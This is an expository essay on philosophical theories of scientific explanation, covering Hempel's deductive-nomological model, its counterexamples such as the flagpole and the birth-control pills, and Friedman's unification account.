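# What counts as a scientific explanation: logical derivation, unification, functional dependence and causation

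## What is a theory of scientific explanation meant to settle?

A scientific explanation answers the question of why a particular event happened or why some regularity in nature holds. Palaeontologists explain the extinction of the dinosaurs by the impact of a large asteroid. Economists explain why a monopolist charges more than competing firms would. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what such answers have in common. A theory of scientific explanation is a general account of the relation that must hold between two things for one to explain the other.

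The modern debate starts with *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), by the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim. Their opening example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column drops for a moment before it climbs. It drops because the heat reaches the glass first and the glass expands, which gives the mercury more room, so its surface sinks. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands much more than glass does, and the column rises. Hardly anyone will deny that this is an explanation, but philosophers disagree about what makes it one.

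Theories of scientific explanation cover everyday answers to why-questions as well as scientific ones, and the literature discusses both the orbits of planets and the tipping over of inkwells. They don't cover explaining what a word means or how to bake a pie, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* makes clear. They are also not about the feeling of having understood. People accept many things as explanations that they ought to reject, as the philosopher Carl Craver (2014) points out in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*, and a theory of explanation should help identify them.

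### Explaining, describing, predicting, justifying

A field guide to birds describes a species accurately without explaining why the species looks or behaves as it does. Wesley Salmon, in *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, recounts two questions that the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used to draw the same distinction between description and explanation. Answering "What is the height of Mount Kilimanjaro?" explains nothing, while answering "Why do kettles hum just before the water boils?" requires an explanation. The distinction is harder to draw when the description is general, as with Snell's law, which describes how light bends as it passes from one medium into another. Craver allows that the different speeds of light in the two media can explain the path of a particular beam, but denies that Snell's law explains why light in general bends.

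Hempel and Oppenheim thought that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in timing. If we already know that an event occurred and then find the argument for it, we have an explanation. If we have the argument before the event, we have a prediction. Craver objects that what leads us to expect an event need not explain it, since the national anthem allows us to predict the start of a ballgame but does not explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim could fairly answer that no law of nature connects anthems with ballgames. Craver's example of brain imaging is harder to answer. Researchers can infer the activity of a brain region from the oxygen in its blood because the two have a law-like correlation, but the activity explains the change in oxygen, rather than the other way round.

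Explaining a fact is also different from justifying a belief in it. In an example from Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), a forecaster announces that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic, and somebody asks why that should be so. This is a request for evidence, since the hurricane has not yet veered. Hempel called such questions reason-seeking and distinguished them from explanation-seeking questions, which take the fact for granted and ask what accounts for it. He also held that a good answer to an explanation-seeking question always supplies possible grounds for believing the fact. But grounds for believing a fact need not explain it. A reliable newspaper report is an excellent reason to believe that a bridge collapsed, but it does not explain why the bridge collapsed.

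### Some terms

The explanandum is the fact, event or regularity that someone wants explained, and the explanans is the set of statements that explain it. Hempel and Oppenheim reserved "explanandum" for the sentence describing the phenomenon, but Hempel later used it for the phenomenon as well, and most writers now do the same. In the thermometer case, the explanandum is that the mercury first drops and then rises. The explanans includes statements about the tube and the water, and laws about how glass and mercury expand.

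One statement is a logical consequence of others if it cannot be false while all of them are true. A counterfactual is a statement of what would have been true if something had been different, such as "if the water had been cold, the mercury would not have risen".

A law of nature is harder to define. Roughly, it is a true generalisation that does not hold merely by accident. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, illustrates the difference with a standard pair of examples. No sphere of enriched uranium has a mass above 100,000 kg, and let us suppose that no sphere of gold does either. The uranium statement is lawful because a few kilograms of enriched uranium are enough for a runaway chain reaction, whereas the gold statement is true only because nobody has ever put so much gold together. So only the uranium statement supports a counterfactual (had something been a sphere of that mass,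 it would not have been enriched uranium). Salmon observes that defining laws this way would be circular, because we decide which generalisations support counterfactuals by asking which of them are laws. The philosopher Jim Woodward, in *Explanation*, lists five criteria that philosophers have proposed for lawhood, including having no exceptions and referring to no particular objects, and reports that none is generally accepted, singly or in combination.

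A variable is a quantity that can take different values, such as a length or a temperature. One variable depends functionally on others when their values fix its value, as in y = f(x). This is separate from what philosophers call "functional explanation", which explains a thing by its purpose, as when a biologist says that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood.

### The pendulum, and four answers

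Philosophers of explanation have a favourite small example, a weight swinging on a string. The time it takes to swing out and back, its period T, depends on the length l of the string and on the acceleration g that gravity gives to a falling body:

T = 2π√(l/g)

For a string of length l = 1.00 m, where g = 9.81 m/s², the square root is about 0.319 and the period is about 2.01 seconds. The physicist Donald Simanek (2015) notes in *Physics Puzzler* that the equation is an approximation for small swings and for a bob of negligible size on a string of negligible weight.

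No variable has a special role in the algebra. The same equation can be rearranged as l = gT²/4π², so someone who measures a period of 2.01 seconds can calculate that the string is 1.00 m long without measuring it. Someone who measures both the length and the period can calculate g.

There are four main accounts of what links explanans and explanandum. On Hempel's deductive-nomological (DN) model, the explanandum follows logically from true premises that include a law the deduction needs. On the unification view, an explanation fits the explanandum into a system that derives many facts from few assumptions or few patterns of argument. On the functional dependence view, the explanandum varies with other quantities in a way that some generalisation describes. On the causal view, the explanans must cite what brought the explanandum about.

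All four accounts can allow that the length of the string explains the period, but they differ on why it does. For a defender of the DN model, it does so because the period can be deduced. The pendulum law and the values of l and g together entail a period of 2.01 seconds, so anyone who knew these premises should have expected it. For a unificationist, this derivation explains the period because it belongs to an economical system. The pendulum law follows, for small swings, from Newton's mechanics, from which physicists also derive the fall of stones and the orbits of planets.

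Someone who emphasizes functional dependence will care more about the periods the pendulum would have under other conditions. The period would fall to 1.00 second if the string were shortened to 0.25 m, and rise to about 4.94 seconds if the original pendulum were moved to the Moon, where g is about 1.62 m/s². On this view, the equation explains the actual period because it also gives the period under these other conditions.

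A causal theorist will say that the pendulum's length and the pull of gravity cause its period, and may add that one can test this by an intervention, an idealised experimental change to one variable that can affect a second only through the first. Hempel did not think the pendulum was a causal case. Its length and period belong to it at the same time, so Hempel called the law connecting them a law of coexistence, as opposed to a law of succession, which concerns how a system changes over time. He thought one would surely not say that the length *caused* the period. It is a little awkward for everyone that the standard example of an explanation is not also a standard example of a causal explanation. Whether Hempel was right about the pendulum depends on what causation is.

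### Arguments or facts?

Philosophers have a prior disagreement about what sort of thing an explanation is. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, distinguished epistemic, ontic and modal conceptions. In Hempel's version of the epistemic conception, explanations are arguments meant to show that one could have expected the explanandum. On the ontic conception, to explain an event is to fit it into patterns in the objective world, whether or not anyone could have expected it. On the modal conception, an explanation shows that the event had to happen. Wright and van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, sharpen the contrast between the first two. They count as epistemic any view on which explanations are representations, including arguments, while on the ontic conception explanations are the things in the world that are represented.

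Craver, who defends the ontic conception, begins from an ambiguity in the word "explains". We can say that Jon, a neuroscience professor, explains the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. We can also say that the flow of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains it. But it would be absurd to say that Jon and the ions explain it, because Jon gives a lecture, whereas the ions produce the pulse. Craver takes the ions' kind of explaining to be basic, partly because we readily say that some undiscovered phenomena have explanations, and that some phenomena may have explanations too complex for anyone to grasp. Such remarks make little sense if an explanation has to be somebody's representation.

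Wright and van Eck reply that to explain something is to account for it, and that one cannot account for anything without representing it as being a certain way. They also argue, and Craver accepts, that if explanations are portions of the world, then no explanation is good or bad, right or wrong. They object that scientists nevertheless spend much of their time arguing about which of several explanations is better. Bokulich, in *Toward an Eikonic Conception of Explanation* (2016), goes further, arguing that scientists explain, in the first instance, a particular representation of a phenomenon and not the phenomenon itself.

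Appeals to how we talk will probably not decide this, since we talk in both ways, but much of the inquiry can proceed without a decision. Craver holds that a text or model conveys explanatory information only if it describes the right features of the world, and Wright and van Eck think that a defender of the epistemic conception can require accuracy too. Both sides therefore still have to determine *which* features a good explanatory text must get right, and the four answers address that question. Wright and van Eck borrow from Bokulich a distinction between what explanations are and how they work. Someone can consistently hold that explanations are representations and that many of them explain by representing causes. So "ontic" does not mean "causal", though the two are often combined. The dispute does matter to whether the logical form of an argument might be enough to make it explanatory,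 and Craver thinks that no purely formal feature could be.

### The tests

Craver argues that a theory of explanation should distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements and determine when a proposed explanation succeeds. In practice, philosophers check whether a theory does both by applying it to cases where the right answer seems clear.

Some of these cases test for relevance. Suppose the bob of our pendulum is red. Every pendulum with a red bob and a 1.00 m string, where g is 9.81 m/s², has a period of about 2.01 seconds. This generalisation is true and not accidental, and together with the facts about this pendulum it entails the period. But the redness doesn't help explain the period. Salmon, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that irrelevancies are harmless to an argument but fatal to an explanation. A theory of explanation therefore needs a way to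 exclude irrelevant facts such as the bob's colour.

Other cases test whether a theory gets the direction of explanation right. We can derive a pendulum's period from its length or its length from its period, but most people would say that only the first derivation explains. The string is a metre long because somebody cut it to that length. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation*, Bromberger turned this asymmetry into an objection to Hempel. Hempel had noticed it too, but doubted that common sense offers any clear grounds for it. In principle, a theory can meet the test either by accounting for the asymmetry or by explaining convincingly why we wrongly believe in it. Few philosophers have found the second option attractive.

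The remaining test is whether a theory covers real science, and it is the hardest to judge. Under Mendel's law of segregation, each of the two variants of a gene has an even chance of ending up in a given sex cell. Biologists rely on this law throughout evolutionary theory, yet it has exceptions, such as meiotic drive, in which one variant gets into more than its share of sex cells. If explanations need laws, and laws have no exceptions, then a large part of biology explains nothing, which is difficult to believe. Woodward reports that some philosophers conclude that explanations do not need laws. Others keep the requirement and count Mendel's generalisation as a law by a more relaxed standard. Woodward comments that it is hard to judge between these views without an adequate account of what laws are.

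## Does deducing a fact from laws explain it?

Hempel and Oppenheim thought that it does, provided the deduction meets four conditions. One of Hempel's later examples shows the idea at its best. A piece of ice floats in a beaker of water at room temperature, with its top standing clear of the surface. One might expect the water to rise as the ice melts, yet the level doesn't change. If we suppose that the ice weighs 92 grams, the explanation runs like this:

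1. A piece of ice weighing 92 grams is floating in a beaker of water at room temperature.
2. Ice melts in water at room temperature.
3. A floating body displaces its own weight of liquid (Archimedes' principle).
4. Melting does not change a body's weight.
5. Equal weights of water at the same temperature have equal volumes.
6. Therefore, the water stands at the same level after the ice has melted as it did before.

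Premise 1 describes particular circumstances, and premises 2 to 5 are laws. The floating ice pushes aside 92 grams of water. When it melts, it becomes 92 grams of water, which fills exactly the space that the submerged part had filled.

### The four conditions

Hempel and Oppenheim's first requirement was that the explanandum (the statement to be explained) follow logically from the explanans (the statements that explain it), since otherwise the explanans would not give adequate grounds for it. Many everyday explanations do not meet this requirement. For example, someone might say that a car overturned because a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have deduced the accident from the blowout alone. Hempel and Oppenheim treated such explanations as incomplete because they leave out laws and circumstances that a full explanation would include.

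They also required that the explanans contain general laws, and that the deduction fail without them. Hempel later illustrated the point with an observation that the philosopher John Dewey made while washing dishes. Dewey set hot glasses upside down on a plate, and soap bubbles swelled out from under the rims and then shrank back, because the trapped air first warmed and then cooled. The argument from "the bubbles swelled and then shrank" to "the bubbles swelled" is valid, but it contains no law and doesn't explain why the bubbles swelled. Hempel thought that only the gas laws make the warming of the air relevant to the bubbles, rather than merely something that happened first.

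Third, the explanans must have empirical content, meaning that observation or experiment could in principle test it. This follows from the requirement of deduction, because an explanans that entails an observable fact can be tested against that fact. Hempel and Oppenheim listed it separately because some explanations offered in the natural and social sciences violated it. Philosophers of their school had in mind examples such as entelechies, the vital forces that some biologists had invoked to explain how organisms develop.

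Hempel and Oppenheim's last condition is that the explanans be true. They considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support it. But if the evidence favoured an account in one century and refuted it in the next, we would then have to say that the account was once a correct explanation and later stopped being one. It is more natural to say that it never was. Hempel called an argument that meets every condition except possibly truth a "potential explanation". He counted chemists' former account of combustion, in which burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston, as a potential explanation.

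The demand for a true explanans and a valid deduction causes some trouble when the thing to be explained is itself a law. According to Galileo's law, bodies near the ground fall with constant acceleration. Physicists explain this by Newton's theory, but Newton's theory implies that the acceleration increases very slightly as a body falls, so strictly speaking it contradicts Galileo's law. Hempel answered that Newton's theory entails that Galileo's law very nearly holds for short falls, and so approximately explains it. This is sensible, though it deduces a corrected version of the law we set out to explain.

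The conditions also allow an explanation to use a narrow law. Premises 2 to 5 of the ice argument jointly imply that whenever ice floating in a glass of water melts at room temperature, the water level stays the same. This law and premise 1 together entail the conclusion, and Hempel accepted that they could explain the event. A person who asked why the level stayed the same might find it unsatisfying to hear that it always does. Hempel agreed that science aims at laws of wider scope, but his model doesn't require them.

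### Expectation and causes

According to Hempel, an argument of this form explains an event mainly because it shows that the event "was to be expected" given the laws and the circumstances. Salmon named this idea nomic expectability ("nomic" comes from the Greek word for law).

Hempel found an attractive case in Galileo. Gunners knew from practice that a cannon shoots farthest when it points 45° above the horizontal. In Galileo's dialogue on the new sciences, a character who has heard this from gunners remarks that understanding why it is so far outweighs learning it from others or from repeated trials. Galileo's laws supply the why. In modern notation, and ignoring the air, a ball that leaves the muzzle at speed v and angle θ travels a distance of

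R = v² sin(2θ)/g

over level ground. The sine is greatest when 2θ is 90°, so the best angle is 45°. The formula also implies that shots at 40° and 50° land at the same distance, because sin 80° equals sin 100°. Galileo pointed with some pride to this second result, which he thought perhaps nobody had ever observed. It is hard to deny that the gunners lacked something that Galileo had, and "they could not have deduced it" is a good first description of what they lacked.

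One might object that we often can't expect an event until it has happened. Investigators may conclude that metal fatigue brought down a bridge when their only evidence that the fatigue was severe enough is that the bridge fell. Hempel replied that he claimed only that someone who had known the explanans beforehand could have predicted the event. He called explanations like the investigators' self-evidencing and denied that they are circular. An astronomer may explain the dark lines in a star's spectrum by the elements in its atmosphere, even when the lines are the only evidence for those elements. This would be circular as a proof that the lines exist, but the astronomer isn't trying to prove that. I think most critics of the DN model could grant Hempel this point.

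Hempel's other argument concerns causes, which many explanations cite. He was unwilling to take causation for granted and simply say that X explains Y whenever X causes Y. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and other empiricists regarded cause, law, explanation and counterfactual as a family of obscure notions, which philosophers should clarify in terms from outside the family. So he turned to a regularity view of causation, in the tradition of David Hume, on which a causal claim implies that events of one kind regularly accompany events of another.

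Hempel argued that every causal explanation commits the speaker to the existence of laws, and that the full version of the explanation is a DN argument. Suppose that dropping a lighted cigarette caused a particular haystack to burn. Each of those events happens only once, so "the same cause always has the same effect" must be about kinds of event. In this case, it means that whenever someone drops a lighted cigarette into hay under conditions of a certain sort, the hay burns. We usually can't list all those conditions, one of which is that the hay must be dry. Hempel compared a causal claim of this kind to a note saying that a treasure is hidden somewhere, which becomes more useful as the location becomes more exact.

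### Laws of succession and laws of coexistence

The argument implies that all causal explanations are DN explanations, but not that all DN explanations are causal. In 1948 Hempel and Oppenheim described their model as an account of causal explanation, but by 1965 Hempel held that only DN arguments that rely on causal laws are causal explanations.

Hempel needed the distinction he applied to the pendulum, between laws of succession and laws of coexistence. Galileo's law of fall is a law of succession, since it relates the distance a body has fallen to the time that has passed. Hempel's examples of laws of coexistence are the pendulum law, Boyle's and Charles's laws for gases, and Ohm's law for electric circuits. Ohm's law relates the current through a wire to its resistance and the voltage across it at the same moment. To explain an event by earlier causes, we need laws of succession. If we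 deduce a current of 2 amperes from a voltage of 12 volts and a resistance of 6 ohms, we have used only a law of coexistence, and on Hempel's view our explanation is good but not causal. He also considered deducing one law from another a non-causal explanation, since Newton's laws, for example, do not cause Galileo's law.

Hempel even allowed later events to help explain earlier ones. Suppose a beam of light starts at point A in the air and arrives at point B under water. By Fermat's principle of least time, the beam takes a path that is quicker than the available alternatives. From the principle, the two endpoints and the optical properties of air and water, we can deduce that the beam passes through some point C on the way. But the beam reaches B only after passing through C. Hempel admitted this may make us uneasy, because we feel an explanation should cite what brought the event about.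 He replied that nobody had made clear what "bringing about" means, or why accounts that cite later events should not count as explanations.

Laws of succession don't settle the direction of explanation either. In classical mechanics, the positions and momenta of the bodies in a system at one time determine their positions and momenta at every earlier and later time. An astronomer can therefore deduce from the positions and motions of the Sun, Earth and Moon tonight that there was an eclipse a century ago. The deduction meets all the model's requirements, but few people would say that the eclipse happened because of where the Moon is tonight.

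### Statistical laws

Many laws give only probabilities, so Hempel proposed a second model, inductive-statistical explanation, for explaining particular events by such laws. Suppose John Jones recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. No law guarantees recovery, but a statistical law makes it highly probable for patients who take the drug, and Hempel thought that this explains why Jones recovered. The premises don't entail the conclusion, but they must give it a probability fairly close to 1, though Hempel declined to name a minimum. Further information can undermine such an argument, though it can't undermine a valid deduction. If Jones turns out to have a strain that resists penicillin, another argument of the same form, also with true premises, makes it highly probable that he will *not* recover. The philosopher Michael Scriven attacked the demand for high probability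 with the case of paresis, a disease that develops only in people with syphilis, and only in a small proportion of them. Scriven held that a patient's syphilis explains the paresis, even though paresis was unlikely beforehand. Hempel answered that only people who buy a ticket can win the Irish sweepstakes, yet buying a ticket doesn't explain why a particular man won. The comparison is good, but not everyone will agree with his verdict, since the ticket does explain why this man won and his neighbour, who never bought one, did not.

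### A definition that let in too much

Besides listing conditions for an explanation, Hempel and Oppenheim tried to define exactly, in formal logic, what it is to explain a particular fact E. Their definition requires that a true general statement T, which they called a theory, and a true statement C about particular things together entail E, and that C not entail E by itself.

They saw that this was not enough. Let T be the law that all metals conduct heat, and let E be the fact that Mount Everest is snowcapped. Let C be the statement "If the Eiffel Tower conducts heat or is not metal, then Mount Everest is snowcapped." The "if" part follows from T, so T and C together entail E. C is also true, because in formal logic an if-then statement is true whenever its second part is true. A law about metals would therefore count as explaining the snow on Everest. To rule this out, they added the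 requirement that some possible set of basic facts, compatible with T, would make C true without entailing E. In other words, it must be possible to establish C without first establishing E.

In 1961 the logicians Rolf Eberle, David Kaplan and Richard Montague found a way round the new clause. Salmon works through their proof in symbols, and the same steps apply to Everest. This time, start from the theory that everything obeys the law of gravitation, and use these two statements:

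- T*: Either everything obeys the law of gravitation, or every mountain is snowcapped.
- C: If the Eiffel Tower obeys the law of gravitation, or if Everest is not a mountain, then Everest is snowcapped.

T* is true because it follows from our theory, since any statement implies "either that statement or another". C is true because Everest is snowcapped. Now suppose that T* holds because everything obeys the law of gravitation. Then the Eiffel Tower obeys it, and it follows from C that Everest is snowcapped. Suppose instead that T* holds because every mountain is snowcapped. If Everest is a mountain, it is snowcapped. If it isn't a mountain, it follows from C that it is snowcapped. So T* and C together entail that Everest is snowcapped, but C alone does not.

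The added clause doesn't help. If the Eiffel Tower did not obey the law of gravitation and Everest was a mountain, the "if" part of C would be false, which is enough to make C true in formal logic. These two suppositions by themselves entail nothing about snow. They contradict the original theory but are compatible with T*, which is why the trick starts by weakening the theory. The same method works for almost any theory and any fact that share no descriptive terms. In Salmon's example, we could start with the economists' law of the diminishing marginal utility of money and end with an explanation of the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*.

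Kaplan proposed a repair in the same year, and Jaegwon Kim proposed another in 1963. Kim breaks C down into the simplest either-or statements that together are equivalent to it, and requires that none of them follow from the explanandum. Here those statements are "Either the Eiffel Tower does not obey the law of gravitation or Everest is snowcapped" and "Either Everest is a mountain or Everest is snowcapped". Both follow from the fact that Everest is snowcapped, so Kim's rule excludes the argument. Salmon regards the problem as a technical defect that a technical fix could remove, and he seems to be right about this trick. But the next group of counterexamples contains no suspicious if-then statements for such a rule to exclude.

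### Flagpoles, pills and hexed salt

A flagpole 10 m tall stands on level ground while the sun is 40° above the horizon. Light travels in straight lines, so the pole, its shadow and the ray that grazes the top of the pole form a right-angled triangle. The length s of the shadow depends on the height h of the pole:

s = h/tan 40° = 10/0.839 ≈ 11.9 m

This is a good DN explanation of why the shadow is 11.9 m long. But we can run the calculation the other way:

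h = s × tan 40° = 11.9 × 0.839 ≈ 10 m

The premises are again true, and the deduction again needs the law about light. By the model's conditions, the pole is 10 m tall because its shadow is 11.9 m long. We can also deduce the sun's angle from the two lengths, so by the same conditions the flagpole and its shadow explain the sun's position. Nobody accepts either explanation. Woodward credits the flagpole case to Bromberger, who published it in 1966.

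Hempel had already considered this problem for the pendulum. He thought we prefer to explain the period by the length because we imagine that we can change the length at will, and so control the period, but not the reverse. He doubted this idea, because we can also change the period at will, by changing the length. And if the pendulum stays in one place, we can't change its length without changing its period. These points are true, but they seem to me to concede the asymmetry, because we change the period by changing the length of the string, and we don't shorten the string by making the pendulum swing faster.

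Hempel also had a more general defence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that such cases raise only pragmatic questions. An argument might have the form of an explanation even if it is of no use to anyone who wants one. The encyclopedia calls this reply cogent, but adds that almost everyone who has since tried to improve on his theory has accepted the objections as legitimate.

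Hempel himself discussed a similar case. Small whitish spots called Koplik spots appear inside the cheeks of people who are about to develop the full symptoms of measles. If the symptoms always follow the spots, we can deduce from a child's spots that a fever is coming. Hempel agreed that we wouldn't want to explain the fever by the spots. He suggested that we may be reluctant because we doubt that the generalisation is really a law, since a doctor might produce the spots alone by a small local injection of the virus. But even if we found that this never works and that the fever always follows the spots, the spots would still not explain the fever, so doubt about the law can't be the whole reason for our reluctance.

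Besides the problem of direction, there is a problem of irrelevance, and the best-known example is Salmon's. John Jones regularly takes birth-control pills. All males who regularly take birth-control pills fail to get pregnant. Therefore, John Jones fails to get pregnant. The argument is valid, its premises are true, and it depends on the generalisation about males who take the pills, but the pills have nothing to do with why Jones fails to get pregnant.

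A defender could deny that the generalisation is a law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this would need a principled basis, and philosophers have no agreed account of laws that could provide one. It also reports a similar example from the philosopher Henry Kyburg (1965) that makes the denial harder still. Every sample of table salt that a witch has touched with her wand dissolves in water. This generalisation has no exceptions, and it supports counterfactuals such as "if a witch had touched the salt on your table with her wand and dropped it in water, it would have dissolved". It therefore passes the most common test for telling laws from accidents, but the witch's touch does not explain why the salt dissolved.

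We could deal with these two cases by adding a condition to Hempel's model that an explanation must use the widest law available. No males get pregnant, with or without pills, and all table salt dissolves, hexed or not. But Hempel was content with the narrow law about ice in glasses of water, and his model as it stands gives no reason to accept that law and reject the one about hexed salt. Wider laws also wouldn't help with the flagpole, where the good derivation and the bad one use the same law.

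These cases show that deducing a fact from laws is not enough to explain it. We can use a true generalisation to show that Jones's failure to get pregnant was to be expected without explaining it. Salmon argued that the bad derivations fail because they do not cite causes. The philosopher Philip Kitcher and others kept the idea that explanations are deductions, but looked for a further condition. Kitcher's condition was that the deduction belong to the most unifying system of arguments. If explanations in mathematics or physics sometimes cite no causes, and can also run in the wrong direction, then Salmon's diagnosis does not cover every case.

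### The tower and the shadow

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen defended Hempel's suggestion that direction is a pragmatic matter. In *The Scientific Image* (1980), he treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and holds that such a question always has two parts that may be left unspoken. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the theory, one part is a set of alternatives, because we ask why this happened *rather than* something else. The other is a relevance relation, the sort of connection an answer must have to the topic, such as being a cause of it. The context of the question determines both.

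The alternatives improve on Hempel's account and make the dispute about paresis less puzzling. "He had syphilis" explains why this man has paresis when his brother, who never had syphilis, does not, but it doesn't explain why he has it when most other people with syphilis do not. Scriven and Hempel may have had different questions in mind.

Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a story. A guest at a country house in France, annoyed that a tower's shadow falls across the terrace, asks why the shadow must be so long. The owner gives an innocent reason for the tower's height. A housemaid later tells the guest that the owner once killed a maid he loved madly, and built the tower on the spot where she died. He made it tall enough for its shadow to reach, at every sunset, the terrace where he had first told her he loved her. In this context, the length of the shadow seems to explain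 the height of the tower. Van Fraassen concludes that the asymmetry comes from the interests of the people who ask, not from the facts themselves, and that it can reverse in an unusual context.

The owner built the tower so high because he wanted a shadow of that length, and he wanted it before there was any tower. Salmon makes the same observation about a trip to an Italian grocery to get fresh pasta. The shopper's desire for pasta, together with the belief that the shop would have some, explains the trip, and this explanation would be just as correct if the shop had sold out. Similarly, if the owner had miscalculated and the shadow had stopped short of the terrace, the tower would be exactly as tall, and for the same reason. So the owner's thoughts about a shadow explain the tower, not the shadow itself, and the story is no exception to the usual direction of explanation.

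Van Fraassen could say that this description merely favours one relevance relation, that of causes, over others. But that reply doesn't settle which relations are allowed. Kitcher and Salmon objected in 1987 that if any relation may count as relevant, then any truth can explain any other, and his theory has the same problem as the 1948 definition.

### Does an explanation need a law?

Scriven's other well-known example poses the opposite problem for Hempel. You reach for a dictionary, your knee catches the edge of the table, and an ink bottle tips over and ruins the carpet. When somebody asks how the carpet got damaged, you say that you knocked over the ink. Scriven thinks this explanation is complete, and that a caveman could have given it with as much certainty as a physicist. It is a single sentence containing no law and no argument. If you tried to supply a law, the best you could do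 would be something like "if you knock a table hard enough, an open ink bottle that is not too secure will spill", and "hard enough" means little more than hard enough to spill the ink.

Hempel replied, in what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "hidden structure" argument, that the sentence must mean more than that you knocked the table and the ink then spilled, since that would only narrate one event after another. The extra claim, according to Hempel, is that there are laws by which events like the first lead to events like the second, though the speaker need not be able to state them. He also doubted the caveman's certainty. A caveman might assume that any opaque liquid will stain any cloth, and so wrongly expect a stain from mercury, or from ink on a specially treated rug. The lack of laws for deducing the stain's exact size and shape is no objection, because nobody had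 offered to explain those.

Critics have answered, as Woodward reports, that people understand such explanations without having the concepts of a law of nature or a valid argument, so it is implausible that the sentence means anything about laws or arguments. I am not sure this is decisive. Hempel pointed out that an experienced carpenter may judge the area of a circle very accurately without knowing the mathematics that defines it, and we don't conclude that the mathematics is irrelevant to circles.

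Combining the inkwell and pill examples gives a stronger objection. Hempel needs the hidden law to distinguish "the ink spilled because I knocked the table" from "I knocked the table and then the ink spilled". But in Jones's case a generalisation links the pills to the outcome, and the pills still don't explain it. Woodward concludes that we can't defend the hidden structure on the grounds that it guarantees causal or explanatory relevance. There may well be laws behind every ink spill, but their existence isn't enough to make the knock relevant to the stain.

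A further difficulty concerns nomic expectability, Hempel's view that an explanation provides understanding by showing that the event was to be expected on the basis of laws. The person who hears about your knee now understands why there is ink on the carpet, but doesn't know the laws and can't carry out the deduction. Hempel could answer that the listener knows roughly what happens to open bottles on tables when people bump into them. This is surely true, but a rough generalisation with many exceptions is not a law in his sense, and it entails nothing about this particular bottle. If it is enough for understanding, then some explanations need a bit of general knowledge but not a deduction from laws.

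## Does fitting a fact into a unified system explain it?

Hempel and Oppenheim defined only what it is to explain a particular fact. They had no account of how one law explains another, and gave the reason in a footnote, which Mulnix (2011) quotes in *Explanatory Unification and Scientific Understanding*. Kepler's laws describe how the planets move around the Sun, and Boyle's law describes how the pressure of a gas rises as its volume shrinks. If we join the two with "and", we get a single general statement that entails Kepler's laws. Deriving Kepler's laws from this statement doesn't explain them, but deriving them from Newton's laws of motion and gravitation does.

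We can't fault the first derivation for having its conclusion among its premises, because we can rewrite any derivation in that form. Newton's laws entail Kepler's, so they are logically equivalent to "Kepler's laws hold" together with "if Kepler's laws hold, then Newton's laws hold". Hempel and Oppenheim thought the real difference was that Newton's laws are more comprehensive, but they had no criterion of comprehensiveness.

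The philosopher William Kneale, whom Mulnix also quotes, pointed out that if you hear there is a lion in your garden and ask for an explanation, you will not be satisfied to learn that there are two lions there, although the first statement follows from the second. Kneale concluded that an explanation must somehow simplify what we have to accept.

### Fewer brute facts

According to Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, this kind of simplification is the essence of scientific explanation. Science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that we must accept without explanation. By "phenomena" Friedman meant general regularities, and he thought Hempel's talk of expectation fitted these badly. We can expect an eclipse before it happens, but Kepler's laws don't happen at a particular time.

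Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases, which treats a gas as a swarm of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics. Suppose that N molecules of mass m fly about in a box of volume V, and that the average of their squared speeds is v². Their impacts on the walls produce a pressure p, where

pV = ⅓Nmv²

If the average kinetic energy of a molecule, ½mv², equals (3/2)kT, where T is the temperature and k is a constant, then pV = NkT. This is the Boyle-Charles law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Friedman says that if the theory did no more than this, it would merely replace one brute fact with another. But the same assumptions also imply that lighter molecules move faster at a given temperature. An oxygen molecule has sixteen times the mass of a hydrogen molecule, so hydrogen should escape through a tiny hole four times as fast, in line with Graham's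 law of diffusion. The theory also gives, within limits, how much heat it takes to warm a gas by one degree. A single brute fact, that molecules obey the laws of mechanics, now replaces three. Planets and falling stones obey the same laws, so we can also derive Kepler's and Galileo's laws from them.

On this view understanding is global, because an explanation makes our whole picture of the world simpler, however strange the most basic facts in that picture are. This is an advantage over the idea that explaining means reducing the unfamiliar to the familiar. Physicists explain the bending of light, which everyone has seen, by electromagnetic waves, which are much less familiar. Friedman adds that we can be familiar with something without understanding it, as most of us are with our refrigerators.

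The philosopher Eric Barnes, whose objection Mulnix discusses, asks why having fewer unexplained premises should improve our understanding of the world if deriving a fact from an unexplained premise leaves that fact as mysterious as before. Mulnix correctly replies that Friedman always accepted explanations with mysterious premises, but Barnes still has a point. The number of unexplained premises falls only because we stop counting the gas laws as brute once we have derived them, so the derivation must improve our understanding of each law. Friedman's best answer is probably that it does so by connecting each law with the others.

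### Counting laws

To say that the number of brute facts has fallen, we have to be able to count them, and writing "and" between two laws should not turn them into one. Friedman counts "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law" as two because we can have sufficient evidence for either part without having sufficient evidence for the whole. He calls such parts independently acceptable. A statement that we cannot divide into independently acceptable parts is atomic, and the size of a set of laws is the smallest number of atomic statements that is equivalent to it.

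Roughly, one law then explains another if the second is among the first's independently acceptable consequences, and adding the first to the set of those consequences reduces the number of laws needed to state the set. The Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws count as four. If we add the laws of mechanics, which entail all four, we can state the whole set with the laws of mechanics alone, which Friedman counts as one. If we add "Kepler's laws and Boyle's law" to the set containing Kepler's laws and Boyle's law, we still need two. Friedman's definition therefore deals with the conjunction problem and gives a reason why the conjunction doesn't explain, which is that it doesn't reduce the number of laws we need.

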